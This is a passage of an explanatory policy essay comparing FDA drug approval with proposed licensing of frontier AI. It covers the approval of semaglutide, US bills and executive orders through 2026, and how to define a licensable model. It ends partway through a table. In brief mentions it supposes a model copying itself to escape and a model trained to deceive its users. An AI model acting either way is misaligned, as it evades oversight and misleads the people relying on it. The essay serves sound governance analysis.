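# FDA-style licensing for general-purpose AI: can it cover the risks, and who would hold the power?

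## What does drug licensing do, and what would it mean to copy it for AI?

Under drug licensing, a company may sell a new medicine only after it has tested the medicine and a government agency has reviewed the results and approved the sale. In the United States, that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European Medicines Agency and dozens of other regulators do the same job elsewhere. Especially since 2023, researchers, company executives and legislators have suggested that developers should similarly need government permission before releasing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

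People often call this idea "an FDA for AI", which leaves most of it undefined. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studied the FDA's history for lessons about AI, called the phrase a "crude formulation" that leads to vague answers. Two Harvard researchers, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), complain in *An FDA for AI?* that the debate has mostly relied on loose metaphors. The FDA reviews trials, inspects factories, negotiates labels, collects reports of harm and can take products off the market, and a proposal for AI might borrow any of these functions.

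### One drug's path to market

Semaglutide, a weekly injection that Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic, went through the usual approval process. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, but federal control begins well before that. Before first giving the drug to people, a company must file an investigational new drug application with animal toxicity data, manufacturing information and study plans. It must also name the condition and patients it has in mind and show that an ethics board has approved the trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The FDA then has 30 days to object. It can order a "clinical hold" if, for instance, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but such holds are rare, according to *Step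 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research.

Trials run in three phases. Phase I usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and identify acute side effects. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and can last two years. Phase III, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, tests whether the drug helps a specific population. It also supplies most of the safety data, because rare side effects seldom show up in small groups. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs get past phase I, 33% past phase II and 25 to 30% past phase III. Multiplied together, those rates mean that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering human testing get through all three phases.

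The last phase of testing for semaglutide consisted of eight trials with more than 8,000 adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Once-Weekly Semaglutide for Type 2 Diabetes*. The trials that FDA staff summarised for outside advisers compared the drug with a placebo and three competing treatments, and one trial tracked cardiovascular outcomes over two years, according to GEN's *After FDA Approval, Novo Nordisk Eyes 2018 Launch for Once-Weekly Diabetes Treatment*. The main result was a fall in A1c, a measure of average blood sugar. A1c is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that researchers can measure much sooner than the deaths and disabilities the treatment is meant to prevent.

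A company that has finished its trials submits a new drug application, which must include every study, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label. Each FDA specialist reviews one part of it, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. The team has 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA guide *Step 4*. The agency may also consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows, before a senior official decides. On 18 October 2017, one such committee backed semaglutide by 16 votes to 0 with one abstention, and the FDA approved the drug on 5 December.

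Reviewers ask whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the manufacturing methods will keep its quality constant. Under FDA guidance, they weigh benefits against risks for the conditions of use described on the label, so approval is not a finding that the drug is safe in general. The approval of semaglutide (Ozempic) that Novo Nordisk (2017) announced covered better blood-sugar control in adults with type 2 diabetes, alongside diet and exercise. The company may not promote a drug for uses outside the label. To add a use, it must file a supplementary application with supporting evidence. In January 2020 the FDA approved a second use for Ozempic, lowering cardiovascular risk in adults with both type 2 diabetes and known heart disease.

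The statute requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, which the FDA long read as at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two FDA leaders made that the norm in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), which announced the end of what they called the "two-trial dogma". Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the single trial must provide most of the evidence, and that the supporting evidence can come from trials of related drugs or from knowledge of how the drug works. Practice had already changed by then. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found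 that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one. The 2026 change needed no new statute, so a licensing law can leave much of the real standard to whoever runs the agency.

The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approval, because even large trials miss some harms. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days, and doctors and patients may report them too. The FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016. A report does not prove that the drug caused the harm, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people took the drug. Since 2008 the FDA has therefore been building Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records. By 2015 it covered 178 million people, though researchers disagree about how much it has achieved. When a danger looks real, the agency can require a new warning, order a further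 study, restrict distribution or withdraw the drug. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 post-approval studies they had committed to.

### How the system grew

Congress built all this in stages over more than half a century. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs from interstate commerce but required nothing of a manufacturer before sale. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that the government had to prove a label was false before it could remove the product. After the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims of a cure, Congress amended it in 1912 to cover them, but only where officials could show an intent to defraud. Intent was hard to prove. When the government took a former shirt salesman to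 court for selling an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes, it presented the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found for the salesman.

In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. In response, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it. The requirement was still weak, because an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act on it within a set time.

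The third step came in 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market, and news of this helped win support for stricter rules. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required proof that a drug works for its intended use. They also ended approval by default, so a new drug could be sold only after the FDA had approved it. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate whether 4,000 drugs it had passed on safety alone since 1938 worked, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*.

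The timing depended on science as much as on scandal. Controlled trials were still developing in the years before 1962, and the FDA demanded more as pharmacology and statistics advanced. A legislature in 1906 could hardly have required the evidence that semaglutide needed, because the methods for producing that evidence did not yet exist.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call the core of this system "approval regulation". They define it as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before it takes a step, such as releasing a product, and then using the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), tied the definition to marketing a product. The later definition is broader and would cover required approval before a company trains a large model as well as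 before it releases one.

The power to veto a product and the power to require tests would each be weaker alone. Without test results, the regulator has no good grounds for telling a dangerous product from a harmless one, and its veto is only an entry barrier, like a fee or a form. If it can require tests but can't block the product, the firm is free to go ahead whatever the results. A veto also gives the regulator leverage over the tests. Because it needs particular results to decide, it can insist on how firms obtain them and check that they did so. Those results give it reasons to approve the product, refuse it or require a warning on the label.

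The combination also changes what firms do before they go to the regulator. Companies would usually launch with less evidence than the agency wants, so they test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from those trials, not the agency's review. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. These claims rest largely on mathematical models in which the regulator can see every experiment, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that real sponsors sometimes hold trial records that the agency does not. They also take no position on whether approval regulation has been good for medicine.

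Much else that goes by the name of regulation, or even of licensing, lacks this combination:

- Registration obliges a firm to make itself known. Drug manufacturers must register their factories with the FDA every year, and registering a factory does not win approval for anything made there.
- Disclosure obliges a firm to publish facts. Since a 1990 law, packaged foods in the US have had to carry nutrition labels, but the maker of a new breakfast cereal does not submit trials of it and wait for permission.
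- Self-certified conformity lets a firm check its own product against a standard. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of this general kind before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, and for most such systems the provider carries it out.
- Professional licensing attaches to a person. Since 1951 federal law has reserved certain drugs for prescription by a licensed practitioner, whose licence covers a whole practice and not one product.
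- Recall works after the harm has begun. In 1989 the FDA recalled dietary supplements containing L-tryptophan after linking them to an outbreak of a muscle and blood disorder. The outbreak caused more than 1,500 confirmed cases and 38 deaths.

The FDA uses several of these tools alongside approval, and an AI regulator could do the same. But a proposal that contains only registration and disclosure is much less demanding than the approval process semaglutide went through, even if its supporters compare it to the FDA.

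### What approval regulation relies on

Drug approval works as well as it does partly because of facts about the drug industry that are easy to overlook. Carpenter and Ezell list these conditions:

- The product is identifiable. The regulated thing is a molecule, and it is the same molecule in every patient, so reviewers can pool the experience of thousands of people.
- The firms are identifiable. Developing a drug costs a great deal, and a company that wants patent protection must come forward and claim the molecule.
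- The risks are measurable. Reviewers know most of the harms to look for. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, for example, and trials are often large enough to estimate how likely it is.
- Testing is observable. Every drug in US trials needs investigational status from the FDA, and hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians also see the work going on.
- Bans are enforceable. A company would struggle to sell an unapproved medicine on any scale, because insurers pay only for recognised treatments and drug enforcement agencies police illegal production. Some trade escapes at the margins, such as supplements and home-grown cannabis.

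They add that all of this is easier with a manageable number of firms, and suggest that approval regulation may work best in an oligopoly, though they concede that they have no proof. That suggestion is awkward for anyone who also worries about a few companies controlling AI.

Regulation helped create several of these conditions. For instance, the law defines what counts as an investigational new drug, and the duty to file an application helps make trials visible. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat the fit with AI as an open question. They think the conditions may not hold yet, but that policy could create some of them.

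### The AI equivalents

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, to fit huge quantities of text, images or other data. A model may have many billions of weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and go into many products. The same model might draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier models usually cost a lot to develop, have capabilities that people could misuse, and may pose risks to society as a whole.

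A model's abilities can change after its developer finishes training it. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset, that alters the weights and can add or remove abilities. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and add software, often called scaffolding, that lets the model search the web, run programs or work through a long task in steps. Scaffolding can make the model both more useful and more dangerous.

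A model's developer is the company that trains it, and a deployer is a company that puts it into a product or service. One company may be both. When they are different companies, the deployer often knows more about how people use the product, while the developer knows more about the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify this open-weight model without asking the developer.

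A patient who injects Ozempic receives the molecule that Novo Nordisk tested, but a bank that fine-tunes a model and connects it to customers' accounts may be running a system that the model's developer never examined. To copy drug licensing, lawmakers would have to decide which needs approval (the original model, the fine-tuned version or the bank's whole system) and who must apply. They would also have to choose the tests and say when the regulator may refuse approval.

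The scope objection is that approval means little for a product that has no single intended use and whose worst harms nobody can reliably measure before release. The capture objection is that the licensed companies would come to steer the regulator in their own interest. The political pressure objection is that an official who can block a model could use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The concentration objection is that costly approvals would leave a few companies, a few officials or an alliance of the two in control of advanced AI.

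## Who has proposed licensing AI models, and how far have governments gone?

Proposals for an AI version of the FDA are older than ChatGPT. In 2016 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt posted *An FDA for Algorithms*, which argued that companies should need a new federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had guarded against harmful misuse. Tutt likened "black-box" algorithms to complex drugs in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes in its survey of such proposals. He also expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises comparable to those the FDA had faced.

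Tutt's plan is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because one agency would demand the evidence and hold the veto. Like drug approval, the plan also relies on a product having an intended use, which suits software that steers a car better than a general-purpose model.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would also have to pass specific tests before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild. Outside experts, not just the company or the agency, would judge whether the model met the stated thresholds. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI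 companies, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment and an agency that could recall models afterwards.

Both men were describing approval regulation, but Altman combined two kinds of permission. A developer would need a licence covering its whole effort, and each model would also have to pass tests, so a company could keep its licence and still be unable to release a particular model.

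That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a short framework that focused more on the company. Developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit it. The senators did not specify whether a licensed company would need new permission for each model. If not, the regime would be more like licensing a bank than approving a drug.

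Markus Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described requiring a government licence for wide deployment, "and potentially" for development, as a more preventive way to make companies comply with safety standards. They gave air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. The poll predates ChatGPT by ten months, so it is weak evidence of what people think about licensing today's models. Such a licence would be approval regulation only if the regulator had to see test results before granting it.

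Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop studied the FDA more closely in *Safe before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They most wanted to copy the FDA's long involvement with a product, from before its design through to monitoring after sale. They too proposed approval regulation, with approval gates for foundation models (roughly what this section calls general-purpose models) and the burden of proving safety on the developer.

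In a report for the AI Now Institute, Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West offer lessons from the FDA's history, "not as a road map", and do not propose licensing. The experts they consulted did not always agree. They see the main attraction of the FDA model as requiring companies to vet their systems before release rather than after. But they warn that approval could become "check-box certification" and distract from laws that agencies can already enforce. They also list four practical problems: deciding where the AI market begins and ends, giving a regulator enough power, defending that power in court, and keeping the industry from capturing the regulator.

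Policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson rejected the whole approach, calling licensing and its companion proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that could cause the United States to lose its lead in computing.

### A design with staged gates

Most of these proposals leave open what would happen between a developer's first plans and the regulator's final answer. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, filled in the steps, borrowing mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, and Salvador counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The AI version would run as follows:

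1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation must enter the process. This compute threshold is meant to leave smaller, presumably safer models alone.
2. Before training begins, the developer needs a Training Authorization. It must describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities will develop and let the regulator verify agreed safety and security measures.
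3. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis and a certification plan. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
4. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments against the list.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy it. The developer also takes on safety and security duties that continue after release.

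Suppose one requirement is that the model must not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer might plan an experiment in which novices attempt related but harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model and some without. The regulator would see the plan before the results existed, which makes it harder for the developer to pick a favorable test afterwards.

This is the most demanding form of approval regulation proposed, with one veto before training and another before release. Salvador wants the first veto because a thief could steal a model during development, or a company could use an unapproved model internally, and a veto at the point of sale would not prevent either.

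Salvador thinks the scheme is workable partly because few companies can afford to train frontier models, which by 2024 cost over a hundred million dollars each, and partly because those companies all develop them in much the same way. But he also lists serious difficulties. Companies might evade the rules, the compute threshold might catch the wrong models, and the process might slow American innovation. Salvador has worked out the order of the gates in detail, but nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model fit to deploy, or reliable experiments for testing each one. He urged agencies, companies and researchers to start work on both before any licensing law came into force.

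### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

Members of Congress meanwhile wrote narrower bills. In 2024 five senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from future models, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. Blumenthal and Hawley followed in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Release would depend on complying with the testing programme, not on the results. The bill would also have required the department to plan a permanent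 system of oversight, which could have included a veto.

The White House took up the subject because of cybersecurity concerns. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. The company gave the model only to a handful of partner companies. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the plan as a vetting system for new models.

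The government had only a small organisation to do the vetting. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. It had completed 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers. That week it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wanted Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year.

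Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the reversal to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Even that draft would not have created an FDA for AI, because it kept the review voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

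He signed a slightly weaker version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies would develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

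The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Both versions set only a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still be within the framework. The period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it.

Order 14409 meets neither part of the definition of approval regulation, because it doesn't require developers to submit to a test or give officials the power to refuse a release. The classified benchmark only determines which models are covered, and it measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but useful to someone making a biological weapon could therefore be left uncovered.

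The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause keeps officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but it does not bind Congress, and a later president could replace the order. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. Thierer doubted that the system was truly voluntary even as signed. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

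Over the summer the administration went beyond this framework and intervened over particular models, including with export controls on Anthropic's. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security. Warner's office complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that basic questions about Order 14409 were still unanswered.

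### Congress considers a veto

Warner had by then introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, to make access compulsory. A developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. It would also have to enter the model in a public registry. Fines for withholding access would start at $100,000 a day, though a developer would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A new board, with members from government, independent research and the AI industry, would work out which capabilities pose a serious risk.

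The NSA could test the model under this bill but could not stop its release. Its findings would inform "voluntary security guidance" for the developer. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* likewise concludes that the bill would not require government approval or force a company to fix the problems testers found. A developer could therefore hand over a model, learn that it was dangerous and still release it on day 22.

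Two House bills that July would instead let the government intervene without requiring approval before release. One, proposed by a group of members after a cyber incident involving OpenAI, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The other, the FRONTIER Act, is mainly a transparency and auditing bill, but it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency, according to Whitford (2026) in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*.

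In September, Senate leaders were reported to be discussing a power to block AI models before release. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters reported the terms on 11 September, citing aides and others close to the talks, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised them. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

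The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which made it harder to accept for groups that wanted strong federal rules as well as state ones. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for the states to go further. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Blumenthal and Hawley were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

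### The events of 29 September

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

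Warner tried to get around the delay that day by asking the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). This bill went further than the one he had introduced in July. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

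Cruz objected, and the bill failed. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies heading for enormous IPOs would put safety ahead of their share price unless the law required it.

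Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company remains responsible for developing its own technology safely. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

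The table compares the main federal measures with the definition of approval regulation.

| Measure | Compulsory testing or access? | Could the government refuse a release? | Approval regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Testing by the Energy Department | Only if the developer does not comply with the programme | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | No | No |
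| Secure AI Development Act (July 2026 bill) | NSA access, 21 days before release | No | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft (September 2026) | Under negotiation | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Possibly |
| AI Safety Board bill (September 2026) | Board access, 45 days before release | Not on the terms that Roll Call reported | No, unless the board's standards became a test for release |
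| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | No | No | No |

Even if the three negotiators' draft included compulsory tests, it could differ from modern drug licensing when the regulator does nothing. A drug company has to wait for the FDA's answer, but under a power to block, a developer could go ahead unless the government acted in time, as drug makers could before 1962. The difference matters a lot for a testing centre with about 30 staff. If such a centre fell behind, safe models would have to wait under a licensing law, while under a blocking power dangerous ones might be released before anyone had examined them.

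Some supporters still wanted the stricter version. Hawley, writing in The Washington Post on 29 September, cited national security in calling for mandatory testing before deployment. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI.

In early December 2026, US federal law still did not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU's AI Act and some American state laws impose other duties on developers. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027, so Warner and the other sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

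## What exactly would be licensed, and at what point?

The bills before Congress apply to new frontier models, but companies change their models so often and in so many ways that it is hard to tell when one is new. A licensing law would have to specify what an approval covers and whether a developer needs one before training a model, before using it internally, or only before releasing it.

### Why a model is harder to pin down than a molecule

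Semaglutide is the same molecule in every dose. Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic for diabetes, Wegovy for weight loss and a tablet called Rybelsus. Each needed its own FDA approval because the dose, form or use was different, but what doctors and reviewers learn about the molecule from one product helps them judge the others.

Anthropic likewise sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas, and organisations must apply to use it.

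Unlike semaglutide, the underlying model keeps changing, and so does the software around it:

- Updates change the model itself. The first pair, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed in September and 5.2 on 9 November, which makes three versions in less time than the FDA usually takes to review one drug.
- Safeguards change too. Fable 5 handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 kept broadly similar limits but let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).
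- Access can widen. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply as well.
- Customers can add tools or fine-tune the model, and may weaken its safeguards by accident or on purpose.
- Distillation makes imperfect copies. A developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The copy has different weights and costs much less to train, but it may keep many of the original's abilities. Fable 5 diverted requests that looked like attempts at this.

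Carpenter and Ezell point out that this also makes evidence harder to pool. If Fable 5.1 caused an accident, the regulator would need to know whether the same thing could happen with Fable 5.2, with Mythos or with a bank's modified version. Conversely, they note that a newly trained model might be so similar to an existing one that it should not count as new.

### Four ways to draw the line

Governments have already tried to single out the most advanced models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act has a category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that such terms are not synonymous. A licensing law could define what needs a license by training compute, measured capability, the finished product or the developer.

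The usual threshold is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act. These laws require things like safety plans and incident reports, not licences, but a licensing law could use the same thresholds.

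*Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the attraction of compute is that officials can measure and verify it fairly easily. For a given type of model, compute also tracks capability closely, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 calculations. Such models reason before they answer and do better on many tasks when they have longer to reason. The same weights can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how much computing power the user pays for.

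It is also unclear what to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and developers spend computing power on generating artificial training data. A future model might keep learning after its release. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

A fixed compute line can also catch too much, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models eventually cross it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, added a condition that training must also cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially dangerous at the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations. The bill's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the next generation of models.

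Measuring capability directly would catch a small, cheap model with dangerous skills. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach, but its classified test covers only cyber skills, and any capability test will miss abilities nobody has thought to test. Such tests can also catch models that mostly do good. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, and its score does not show whether safeguards keep attackers from using it.

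Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability line would discourage companies from investigating their own models, since finding a dangerous ability would bring them under the law. The regulator could test models itself, but then it would need some other rule for choosing which ones to test. It may also be uncertain whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Under a capability rule, the need for a licence could depend on a judgement like this.

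Licensing the finished product comes closest to what the FDA does with Ozempic and Wegovy. Officials would review a model along with its safeguards, tools and permitted users. But a general-purpose model goes into so many products that most license applications would be for harmless ones. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, was not a licensing bill but had the same problem. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

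A product rule also puts much of the work on businesses that know little about the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that deployers often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive its users, a hospital that buys it would have difficulty detecting that. The rule also wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally, since these never become products.

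Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and argue that these companies change much more slowly than their models. Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

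They compare AI with banking. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. An AI developer can similarly be careless in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. It might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own one model that can act independently and another that contains dangerous biological knowledge, each tolerable by itself but hazardous together.

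A spending threshold for developers would miss a company that reaches the frontier cheaply, perhaps by distillation, and a customer who fine-tunes a model into something more dangerous. It could also catch a company that spends heavily on mediocre models. Supervising whole companies also takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas the federal AI testing centre had about 30 staff in May 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom to regulate but leave open what a covered developer would have to do, so their proposal is not yet a licensing scheme. Lawfare reports that by 2026 executive branch officials were considering another developer-based scheme, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

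### How many approvals for Fable and Mythos?

The four rules produce very different workloads when applied to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Suppose Anthropic releases a modest update a few weeks after launch, and a bank then fine-tunes Fable for its own staff.

| What the law licenses | The November launch | The update | The bank's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above a compute line | One, if training crossed the line | None if only the new training counts, one if the total counts | None |
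| Models above a capability line | One for the shared model, or one for Mythos alone if officials test each product with its safeguards on | One if every new version needs approval, but a test in any case | Unknown until somebody tests it |
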